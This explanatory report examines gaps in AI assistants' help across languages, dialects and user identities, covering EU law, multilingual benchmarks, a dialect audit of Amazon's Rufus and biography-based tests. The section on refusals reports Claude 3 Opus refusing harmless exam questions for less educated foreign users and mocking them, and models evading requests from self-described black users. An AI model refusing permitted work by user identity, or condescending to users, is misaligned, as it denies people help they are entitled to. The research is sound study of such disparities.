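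These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This makes it easier to learn which groups a system serves badly, though the risk to the people whose data a developer uses remains.

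A general assistant that answers a tax question is not high-risk merely because the question matters to the person asking. It would come under Article 10 if, for example, a public authority used it to assess who qualifies for a benefit. Even then, the requirement mainly concerns the people the system assesses, and a system could satisfy it while giving poor explanations to some of the people who consult it. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. The summary might show how little Creole the data contains, but those duties do not require the developer to add more.

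An older European law, the Race Equality Directive of 2000, may apply more broadly. It forbids indirect discrimination by ethnic origin in goods and services available to the public, meaning neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Language is not a protected ground, so a Creole speaker in Paris would have to persuade a court that worse answers in Creole disadvantage Haitians as an ethnic group. The developer could argue that the shortage of Creole text justifies the difference.

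## Comparing the quality of help across languages

Groups defined by language are the easiest to compare, because an investigator can give a model the same request in English and in Creole and compare the answers. Published results vary widely. On a test of school mathematics, a Google model from 2025 did almost as well in Telugu, a major language of southern India, as in English. On a harder puzzle, a newer Google model scored as much as 45 points lower in Telugu than in English. Both results can be right, since the tests differ so much in difficulty, but a faulty test can also produce a false gap or hide a real one.

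### How to run the comparison

Suppose a team wants to know whether an assistant gives people like Marie worse tax advice. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write 200 tax questions in English, with an answer key checked by an accountant.
2. Translate them into Creole, and ask native speakers to compare every translation with the original.
3. Put each question to the same version of the assistant in both languages, with the same settings and in a fresh conversation. Repeat this a few times, since answers vary.
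4. Grade all the answers by one set of rules, and have bilingual people regrade a sample in each language.
5. Compare the results question by question.

Comparing results question by question makes better use of the data than comparing two averages. Suppose the assistant gets 140 of the 200 questions right in both languages, 30 right only in English, 10 right only in Creole, and 20 wrong in both. Its accuracy is 85% in English and 75% in Creole. The 160 questions with the same result in both languages give no evidence about which language gets better answers. If the assistant served both equally well, the other 40 would split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand tests. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

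### What can fake or hide a gap

A mistranslated question can make a good model look bad. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) includes a task in which an AI assistant must find calendar events whose titles begin with "Research". The machine translations into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese rendered "titles" as job titles, so the assistant filtered by people's occupations and found nothing. It failed all three attempts in each of those languages and passed all three in English.

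The reference translations used to score a model can also be wrong, as Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra found in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026). They took theirs for Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers, from a large collection gathered on the web. The "Fongbe" translation of one English sentence was Chinese in Latin letters, and the translation of another was a string of corrupted characters.

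Testing a model with translated questions can also hide a gap in the quality of help between languages. Translated questions often keep the phrasing of the English original, which a model trained mostly on English may handle better than the way speakers of the other language actually write.

A test that is too easy also hides gaps, because every language scores near the top. If a model gets 99% of simple sums right in English and 98% in Telugu, it could still do much worse in Telugu than in English on harder problems. A test that is too hard hides gaps as well, since every language scores near zero.

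Questions about a foreign culture are harder to deal with. Many multilingual tests are translations of MMLU, a large English multiple-choice exam that includes questions on American law and history. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Equality has a Price* that such translations remain centred on the English-speaking world. A low score in Telugu may show only that the model recalls American case law poorly in Telugu, which few people in Hyderabad need it to do. A high score doesn't show that it can explain an Indian ration card. Testers can write new questions in each language instead, but then one set may be harder than another. The problem hardly arises for Marie, who needs American tax law explained in Creole.

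Automatic graders add errors of their own. Some compare a model's wording with a reference translation, and others are language models that act as judges. Adjovi and colleagues used five automatic scores to grade translations by four models. For Hausa, native speakers preferred GPT-4o Mini, while all the automatic scores ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first. For Fongbe, a score called COMET ranked a small Qwen model first, though its output was so poor by other measures that the researchers did not ask anyone to read it. COMET relies on an older language model that had no Fongbe in its training data.

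Language models that act as judges can report errors that aren't there. In one of the Spanish tests by Caciolai and colleagues, the judge rejected an email for misspelling the name "Dupont" as "Dupon", although the assistant had spelled it correctly. The team also found that the judge's instructions contained only English examples, so they rewrote the instructions and compared the judge's verdicts with human ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement was 0.97 in English and Mandarin and lowest in Turkish, at 0.89.

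*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) lists other factors that can distort a comparison, including the format of the answer, the language the model must reply in, and earlier exposure to the test. Exposure matters because the English version of a well-known test may be widely available online. A model trained on it has an advantage on the English test that real users would not notice.

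### Puzzles that get harder until the model fails

In *XLGoBench* (2026), Jain, Jyothi and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a test that avoids most of these faults. They wrote five kinds of puzzle that they could make as hard as they liked. A program can check the answers, so the test doesn't rely on a fallible judge.

| Puzzle | What the model has to do | What makes it harder | Usual range |
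|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Put jumbled transactions in order and calculate the merchant's final wealth | Transactions | 100–600 |
| Rooms and keys | Follow a series of keys from room to room and name the last room | Rooms | 32–2,090 |
| Uncertain rooms | Do the same when each key may open either of two rooms, and name the eight likeliest last rooms | Rooms | 9–61 |
| Friends | Find the shortest chain of friends between two people | Friendships | 70–720 |
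| Tournament | Rank the players from the results of their matches | Matches | 100–400 |

The puzzles need little translation because each prompt is built from about five sentence templates, used repeatedly. Native speakers compared each template with the English and read five complete prompts in every language. People in the puzzles have labels such as A1234, which avoids confusion over whether "Bob" and "Robert" are the same person. The instructions for formatting the answer stayed in English, so the test may understate the difficulty of a prompt written entirely in, for example, Telugu.

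The team tested four models in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu. For each type of puzzle in each language, it used fifty puzzles at each of twenty difficulty levels, which came to about 140,000 prompts. It then fitted a smooth curve to each model's accuracy, which starts near 100% and falls towards zero as the puzzles get harder.

The gap is the largest vertical distance between the English curve and the curve for the other language. Jain and colleagues call it the signed maximum divergence:

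SMD = *f*(English, *c*) − *f*(other language, *c*)

Here *f* is accuracy and *c* is the difficulty at which the two curves are furthest apart. A positive result means the model did better in English. For example, with about 667 rooms, Gemini 3 Flash solved roughly 86% of the rooms-and-keys puzzles in English and 32% in Hindi, so the SMD is about 53 points.

The table below averages the SMD over the five puzzles.

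| Model | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic | Hindi | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 15.1 | 16.3 | 21.3 | 18.1 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.2 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 16.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.0 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Average | 5.8 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 14.9 |

Telugu and Tamil had the worst results overall, and Jain and colleagues suggest that training data may contain relatively little of either. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did 25 points better in Chinese than in English on the friends puzzle. Results also varied greatly between puzzles, which the averages don't show. Both Gemini models did clearly worse in all six languages on the tournament puzzle, while Flash-Lite showed no significant gap in any language on the friends puzzle.

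These figures describe the worst point on the curve and overstate what a user would usually experience. On the tournament puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash was 35 points behind in Telugu at the worst difficulty level, but only 8 points behind on average across the whole range. Chance also affects the figures somewhat, because the formula takes the largest gap between two noisy curves. Individual results typically have a standard error of 4 to 8 points.

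The gaps seem to be real. All the models scored close to 100% on the easiest puzzles in every language, which they could hardly have done with badly garbled templates. For the two Gemini models, the researchers also translated the template from the worst language back into English and reran the puzzles, and accuracy changed by no more than about 1.7 standard errors. The models also did not fall behind because they reasoned less in other languages. The length of a model's reasoning was significantly related to the gap in only two of twenty combinations of model and puzzle.

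MGSM, the mathematics test on which Gemini 2.5 Flash did so well in Telugu, is a translated set of school word problems. The model was only 1.2% behind in Telugu, and Jain and colleagues say it's unclear whether that gap reflects the model or mistakes in the test. Their results suggest the gap is small because MGSM's problems are short and a capable model solves nearly all of them. A developer who relied on MGSM would conclude that Telugu speakers get equally good help. They probably do for a short sum, but a gap appears when the model has to keep track of hundreds of facts at once.

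Jain and colleagues accept that their puzzles, such as ranking the players in a 200-match tournament, don't correspond directly to realistic uses. Equal scores across languages also wouldn't prove that a model serves speakers of those languages equally well, since it could solve the puzzles perfectly in Tamil and still write a clumsy Tamil letter.

### Assistants that carry out tasks

The test by Caciolai and colleagues at Meta comes closer to everyday use. It measures agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks themselves. Each agent works on a simulated phone with email, a calendar, contacts and other apps, and gets an instruction such as to save some flats to a list and email the broker their average price. The test has 160 tasks for each of four skills: carrying out instructions, searching, adapting when something changes, and handling ambiguous requests. A Gemma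 model translated everything into ten languages: Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | English | Average of the ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
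| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

Every agent did better in English than in the other languages, but Claude in those languages still beat all its competitors in English. A user who can choose between assistants may gain more by switching to a better one than by switching to English.

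Counting the best of three attempts is generous, because most people ask once and act on the result. Claude's gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt and 17.5 points when a task counted as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. So Claude can usually do the task in other languages, but less reliably.

The gaps also vary by language. Claude solved about 83% of the tasks in English, 79% in Spanish and 69% in Japanese. The weakest agent, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, solved 57% in English and 28% in Hindi. Across the agents, performance fell most in Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. The web has a lot of Mandarin and Japanese text, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. Writing systems cause some of the drop. In 88 of 939 scenarios in these three languages, Claude's failure was related to script, most often because it searched for only one written form of a name.

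#### How much of the gap is the agent's fault

Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the grader, based on Claude Opus 4.7 alone. After discarding runs that had crashed for technical reasons, they used another language model to compare a sample of the failed runs with successful English runs of the same tasks and label the cause of each failure. Five people checked 140 of these labels and agreed with 128.

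The choice of which failures to sample matters a lot, and a team that looked only at complete failures would have attributed most of the gap between languages to translation. When Claude failed a task on every attempt in the other language, translation was the cause in 59% of cases and Claude in 33%, since a badly translated question usually makes every attempt fail. When Claude failed only some of the attempts, it was the cause in 75% of cases. The published total implies that these occasional failures made up about 53% of the failed runs, so Claude's overall share is roughly 0.47 × 33% + 0.53 × 75% = 55%.

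The estimate might slightly overstate Claude's errors. The grader fails an agent that makes the wrong number of changes, even if the agent corrects its mistake and the final result is correct. The classification counts these cases as agent errors, though the linguists on the team thought the grading was largely at fault.

In other cases the estimate understates the agent's failures. One instruction was "Delete my contact from the US", but there were two such contacts. In English, Claude asked which one to delete. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, where a noun doesn't have to show whether it is singular or plural, it deleted both. The study classes this as a translation defect. But a Mandarin speaker could easily type the same sentence and lose both contacts, so a measure of service quality should count it as an agent failure.

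#### Larger models and longer reasoning

Bigger models did not close the gap. The team tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5, an older model family. On a single attempt, the smallest scored 17.8% in English and an average of 9.7% in the other languages, a difference of 8.1 points. The largest scored 31.6% and 18.8%, a difference of 12.7 points. Scores rose in every language, and English gained the most points. Relative to English, though, the other languages improved slightly, from 55% of the English score with the smallest model to 60% with the largest.

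More reasoning helped only a little. Raising Claude's effort from its second-highest setting to its highest reduced the average gap across Italian, Japanese and Turkish from 9.2 points to 7.8. The gap practically disappeared for tasks that required adapting to a change, but for carrying out instructions in Japanese it was still 19 points at the higher setting. The study did not compare these settings with low effort in the same way, so the effect could be larger at lower settings.

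### The official languages of the European Union

Hakimov and colleagues tested nine models in all 24 official EU languages and six others. Each model played fourteen dialogue games with copies of itself, including one where it described a word without using forbidden terms and one where it negotiated over how to divide a set of items. The score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the share of games a model finished within the rules by how well it played them. The table covers six of the nine models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 are commercial, and the others are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

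| Model | English | German | Latvian | Romanian | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 85.5 | 79.9 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 50.3 | 37.8 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50.6 | 57.9 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 16.9 | 34.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

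Hakimov and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, as in English. Mistral Large 3, made by a French company, scored less than a quarter as high in Maltese as in English. All seven open-weight models had their worst result among EU languages in Irish or Maltese. This matters for public bodies that would rather run a model on their own computers than send citizens' questions to an American company, because the models they can download serve small languages badly. The models also cost more to run in most other languages than in English.

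Romanian was GPT-5.4's worst language, even though it has far more speakers and far more text than Maltese. The test may be at fault. GPT-5.2 translated the game files and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected them, but native speakers checked only six languages, which did not include Romanian, Irish or Maltese. In a few combinations of game and language, hardly any games finished, which the researchers attribute to the software that reads the models' moves. They also ran each language only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

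The choice of translators is another concern, because both came from the same families as the two models that did best and may have given those models an advantage. Caciolai and colleagues checked for such an advantage in their own test by having Gemma and Qwen each translate the tasks and then attempt both versions. Gemma's advantage on its own family's translations was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If that result also holds here, a shared model family cannot explain leads of 16 and 26 points over the best open-weight model.

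### African languages

The newest overview for Africa is Azime, Alabi and colleagues' *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), but it covers old models, the best of which, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 across seven tasks in English and 67.0 across fourteen African languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similar gap, and the open-weight Gemma 3 27B averaged 79.5 in English and 52.6 in the African languages.

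The gap depends heavily on the task. GPT-4.1 was only 3 points worse in the African languages at recognising what a user wanted to do, such as book a flight, but 22 points worse at mathematics. An assistant with that profile would recognise a question about a loan but often get the repayments wrong, and it might sound just as confident when it did.

Some of the English scores look suspicious. GPT-4.1 got 73.9 on reading comprehension, while Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller and older model, got 93.7. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to be worse at reading English, so the test probably marked some of its correct answers wrong because of their phrasing. If so, the true gap in reading is larger than the 9 points reported.

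An average for African languages also combines very different results. When Adjovi and colleagues asked three people per language to rate fifty translations from English on a scale of 1 to 5, models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 4.0 and 4.5 in Hausa and between 1.0 and 2.2 in Fongbe. Hausa has 58 million speakers and an established written tradition. Few Fongbe speakers learn to write the language at school, so it is difficult even to find people to grade the translations.

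### How large the gap is in late 2026

On short questions in widely written languages, the best models now perform almost as well as they do in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports results on translated MMLU questions as a percentage of each model's English score, and now covers 42 languages and current models such as Claude Fable 5.2. In an earlier edition, one Anthropic model already reached 96.8% of its English score in Hindi and 95.7% in Bengali, but 89.8% in Swahili and 80.3% in Yoruba. Another model on the list reached only 52.7% in Yoruba.

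Expressing a score as a percentage of the English score understates the gap between languages, because guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the English score was 90%, a Yoruba score at 80.3% of that level is about 72%. Subtracting the 25 points available by guessing from both scores leaves Yoruba at about 73% of the English level.

The gap in reading comprehension can be modest even in less widely written languages. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages. Open-weight models fell much further behind.

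Newer models are also narrowing the gap between low- and high-resource languages in translation. *M-GATE* (2026) compared models by release date and found that the average score for low-resource languages had risen from 0.33 to 0.51, with the best recent models at about 0.74. The average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because it had little room to improve. Commercial developers have replaced most of the models in the studies above, so the gaps for their newest systems may be somewhat smaller than the published ones.

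The gap is still substantial when an agent carries out a task with many steps. On a single attempt, the difference between English and the average of ten major languages was 7.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.0 for Claude Opus 4.7. If the agent accounts for 55% of the difference in both cases, the real gaps are about 4 and 8 points, and the test causes the rest. Downloadable models have much larger gaps in small languages, and even the commercial models of 2025 were nearly useless as translators for languages like Fongbe.

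The amount of text in a language only roughly predicts how well a model will work in that language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* tested five models in English, in Portuguese as a well-resourced baseline, and in sixteen other languages. It found a smaller comprehension gap for Swahili than for Portuguese. So a developer cannot safely infer how well its model works in Haitian Creole from its results in French, or from an average over "low-resource languages". Haitian Creole is not among the languages in XLGoBench, OmnilingualGAIA2 or the European study.

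Developers have been slow to publish such results. Anthropic first included the accuracy gap for low-resource languages in its safety and capability report for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Caciolai and colleagues found no multilingual results in OpenAI's report for GPT-5.4.

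## Comparing the quality of help across dialects and kinds of user

Marie could ask her tax question in English, which assistants usually handle best, but she might still get worse help than Dana. Mistakes in her English may lead the assistant to misinterpret her question, and an assistant that saves information from earlier conversations may have a record that she comes from Haiti and left school early. Researchers test for such gaps by keeping the request the same and changing either how the user writes or what information the model has about the user. The results range from no difference in quality, when only the user's name changed, to a difference of more than 60 percentage points, when some questions lacked the verb "is".

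### How to audit a chatbot across dialects

Harvey and colleagues set out a five-step audit for people who can send questions to a chatbot but can't inspect the model behind it. They tried it on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant.

1. Choose a target. Rufus was available to all of Amazon's American customers, and it ran on Amazon's own model, so tests of other companies' models revealed little about it.
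2. Collect realistic questions. The team took 30 that Amazon had published, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?"
3. Rewrite the questions. The team put each one into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and kept the standard American original. It then made every version less formal in stages, by removing capitals, then punctuation, and finally adding typos. Thirty questions in six varieties at four levels of formality make 720 prompts.
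4. Collect the responses. The researchers typed the prompts into Amazon's phone app by hand and cleared the chat history each time. They sent each prompt once, because Rufus gave the same answer when they repeated one.
5. Evaluate the responses. The team counted incorrect answers and "unsure" ones, in which Rufus asked for clarification or replied that it had no access to the information.

What counts as a good answer depends on the chatbot's job. A shopping assistant should answer a direct question, but Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the education charity Khan Academy, is supposed to guide pupils to the answer without giving it away.

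The second step matters because earlier dialect tests often relied on old tweets. One collection pairs tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by paid online workers. The workers had instructions to correct punctuation, remove emoticons and keep swear words, but many removed the swear words too. A model that responds more harshly to the original tweet may therefore be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect. Also, few people write to a shopping assistant the way they write to their friends on Twitter.

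### What the audit of Rufus found

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard English versions, and it gave unsure answers more often in Indian and Singaporean English. Typos made the problem worse. When a typo turned "OLED" into "Olde", Rufus described the televisions as having a vintage look.

Rufus failed most clearly on questions that left out the verb "to be", such as "This jacket machine washable?" Linguists call this zero copula, and it is a regular grammatical feature of African American and Singaporean English. When questions about a particular product included the verb, Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6%). Without the verb, Rufus got 25 of 36 wrong (69%), because it searched for other products instead of answering.

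These 144 prompts are 24 versions each of six questions, so they are weaker evidence than 144 separate questions would be. Some versions also differed in other ways, although Harvey and colleagues call the two sets otherwise identical. In their published example, "this here jacket machine washable?", the rewriting also added "here". Even so, a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance, and it gives Amazon a specific fault to fix. A shopper can get round the fault by reading the product page, but someone who asks a tax assistant "My sister my dependent?" may have no such page to check.

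### The limits of rewriting text by rule

The team rewrote its questions with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules from an atlas of English. Eighty-four linguists compiled the atlas, which records how common 235 features are in 51 varieties. The program inserts a feature every time if it is obligatory in the chosen dialect, 60% of the time if it is neither rare nor pervasive, and 30% of the time if it is rare.

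Because the program draws features at random, a sentence can end up with none of them or with more than any speaker would use at once. The atlas lists 32 features for Chicano English, one of them pervasive, and 76 for Appalachian English, 19 of them pervasive. As a result, many of the "Chicano" prompts were identical to the originals, while some Appalachian prompts changed so much that the team discarded and regenerated them. The audit found no significant deficit for Chicano English, but this is weak evidence of equal service because many of the prompts were unchanged.

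The rules cover grammar and a little pronunciation, but not vocabulary. Native speakers had checked the program's output in four of the five dialects, all but Singaporean English. That was also the only dialect that drew significantly more wrong answers than standard English when both contained typos. Some of that gap could come from sentences that no Singaporean would write.

Harvey and colleagues accept that their results are direct evidence of bias against text in African American English, but not against black Americans, many of whom may write differently to a company's chatbot. Having speakers write the questions themselves would be better, but it takes time and money. The team prefers the rules to asking a language model to imitate a dialect, because models tend to exaggerate.

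### Testing the real product or a copy

Typing 720 prompts into a phone is slow, so an auditor can instead build a copy of the chatbot by giving a publicly available model the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the chatbot), and then question the copy automatically. Harvey and colleagues recommend this only if the auditor knows both the underlying model and the system prompt. The copy also lacks any other software built into the product. Khanmigo, for example, uses a calculator for arithmetic, so an auditor shouldn't assume it makes the same arithmetic mistakes as a copy.

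Rufus was a poor candidate by these standards, but the researchers copied it anyway as a demonstration. They gave GPT-4o mini a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's, though they could not confirm that it was, and sent the copy 1,620 prompts. The copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so they scored it only on whether its responses expressed uncertainty. On that measure it matched the real Rufus more than 90% of the time, and it also did worse in the less prestigious dialects.

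If unsure answers are rare, 90% agreement is weak evidence that two chatbots behave alike. Two chatbots that were each unsure about an independent, random 5% of the questions would agree about 90% of the time. An auditor should therefore check how often the copy and the product are unsure about the same questions. The copy also could not have revealed the most serious fault, the searches for other jackets, because those counted as incorrect answers and the copy was never scored on correctness. A copy is useful for choosing which dialects to examine more closely, but conclusions about a product require testing the product itself.

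### Putting a biography before the question

A model may also give worse answers because of information it has about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by placing a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions. A thousand questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. They ran every test four times on three models from early 2024 and also asked the questions with no biography.

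The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly in an experiment with four biographies. The two biographies from each country differed only in education.

| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
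| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy on the same questions fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user. Less education lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for the American user and by 25.5 points for the Iranian. A test that varied only nationality among educated users, or only education among Americans, would have missed most of this drop.

The size of the drop depends on the biography. In another experiment, Claude scored about 80% for both a man and a woman from Iran with less education, compared with the earlier 69.3%. That is still a loss of 16 points. Claude scored about 84% for comparable Chinese users and 92% for comparable Americans. GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points on science questions for all the less educated users in that experiment, a small but statistically significant drop.

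Llama 3's results are harder to interpret. Prejudice against less educated people cannot explain why it did worse on science questions for the educated American than for the less educated one. When the team used biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, Llama 3 scored about 90%, slightly better than with no biography. Llama 3 is a small model and may have been distracted by the text of some biographies. On TruthfulQA, it did better with an Iranian biography than with none.

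Some foreign users also got good results. Claude scored 78.2% on TruthfulQA when given no user biography, 81% to 82% for educated Chinese users, and 72% to 76% for educated Iranians. MIT News' *Study*, the university's own article about the research, reports significant drops for all three models on both tests, which makes the pattern sound more uniform than it was.

A model can even be more accurate for users whose biographies show less education. *Robust or Suggestible?*, a 2025 test of drug-safety predictions, found that Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, was more accurate for personas with less education or unstable housing than for postgraduates and people with private insurance. Investigators should therefore not assume that the groups people usually look down on will get the worst results from a model.

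#### Refusals and condescension

Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if the model chose none of the answers. The table gives the percentage of questions refused, averaged over both sets.

| User described in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
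| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Refusals explain a good part of Claude's lost accuracy. Across the five biographies of less educated foreign users that have published scores, its accuracy on the two tests fell by about 11 points on average, while refusals rose by about 7. The refusal figure may include other biographies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that up to two-thirds of the lost answers were refusals rather than mistakes. Claude often gave other users the correct answers to the questions it refused. In one reply to a less educated user, it wrote that it "would not want to guess and possibly mislead you".

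Claude also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia when they asked about certain topics, including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks. It answered the same questions for other people. The questions came from exams or concerned common misconceptions, so they lacked the danger that might justify caution about a topic like nuclear power.

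The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. One began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words you're throwin' around there!" These percentages are shares of refusals, not of all answers. If the 43.74% rate also held for less educated foreign users, whom Claude refused 10.9% of the time, about one in twenty of the answers they received was condescending. At that rate, a user who asks a few questions a day would get a condescending answer about once a week.

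### Do real users introduce themselves like this?

One objection to the study is that people don't normally begin a science question with a paragraph about their hobbies, nationality and lack of schooling. The biographies were also rather crude. The team had GPT-4 write many of them by asking it to describe someone "very uneducated" or someone who also "speaks poor English", and language models tend to caricature such people. A model that receives a caricature may respond by role-playing. One of Claude's replies contained a stage direction about speaking in simple, broken English, which fits that explanation.

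Poole-Dayan and colleagues reply that assistants now collect this information even when users don't introduce themselves. ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about a user and uses them in later conversations. They add that models can infer a user's age, gender and education from her writing, so a model may gather similar information about her even if she never describes herself.

The reply shows that the question matters in practice, but not that the gap would be as large. A memory feature might store "lives in Tehran" and "prefers short answers" among fifty other facts, which is a much weaker signal than a biography written to display a lack of education. A model that can infer a trait also doesn't necessarily act on it.

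The closest evidence from real accounts comes from Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), who had ChatGPT users enter test prompts themselves. According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the study found that performance generally got worse when the model had personal information about the user, both in these accounts and in simulations with user profiles. This agreement supports testing with simulated profiles, but it doesn't establish whether performance drops more for poorly educated or foreign users than for others.

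### Changing only the user's name

OpenAI studied a subtler signal, the user's name, which ChatGPT may have access to through its memory or instructions the user has written. The researchers gave the model the same requests with different names attached and had another language model compare the responses. The study covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, 66 tasks and six language models. Its researchers use the term "first-person fairness" for fairness to the person using a chatbot, as opposed to fairness to someone a chatbot is judging, such as a job applicant.

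OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reported no difference in overall response quality. Users' names sometimes changed the content, and fewer than 1% of those changes reflected a harmful stereotype. In one example, a user asked for simple project ideas for "ECE". The model suggested early childhood education projects when the user had a woman's name, and electrical and computer engineering projects when the user had a man's name. The early childhood education answer might be excellent but would be no use to a female engineering student.

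That example shows a weakness in scoring the quality of responses without knowing what the user wanted. Two fluent, accurate lists of projects would score the same, even though the engineering student would have to ask again. It also matters that OpenAI was testing its own product. The company acknowledged that many users don't share their names, that other information probably affects fairness too, and that the study dealt mainly with English conversations and common American names.

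OpenAI still evaluates this. Its July 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6 has a section on first-person fairness.

### Stating an identity and writing in a dialect

A model that treats users differently may be responding to the identity they state or to the way they write. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the two in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They gave two open-weight models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a short one-sentence response. In three versions, the user introduced himself as a black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the others, the user gave no introduction and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

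Of the two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, while Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the self-described black user than the white one. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. Some confusion was understandable because the prompt was a sentence fragment, but the confusion should not have depended on the user's race.

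The counts of evasions suggest that the introduction itself did most of the damage:

| Version of the request | Evasions | Approximate share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction as a black man | 630 | 28% |
| Introduction as a white or Singaporean man (two versions together) | 848 | 19% |
| African American English, no introduction | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no introduction | 95 | 4% |
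| Singaporean English, no introduction | 16 | 1% |

In these results, users fared better by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belonged to it, as Haq and Saldías emphasise. But the standard English speaker with no introduction also fared far better than the white man with one. African American English made almost no difference compared with standard English, and Singaporean English seems to have helped. Each dialect was represented by a single fixed instruction, so the Singaporean result may be due to that instruction's wording.

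The experiment never combined an introduction with a dialect. A real user with a memory feature switched on may supply both, and two signals together can produce much worse results than either alone, as happened with Claude and the less educated Iranian user.

Another difference from the Rufus audit is that Haq and Saldías changed only the instruction and left the material in standard English, whereas Harvey and colleagues changed the question itself. Gemma could infer even from an unusual instruction that it should write a sentence, but Rufus often failed to recognise a question about a jacket when the verb was missing.

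### Fluency and writing style

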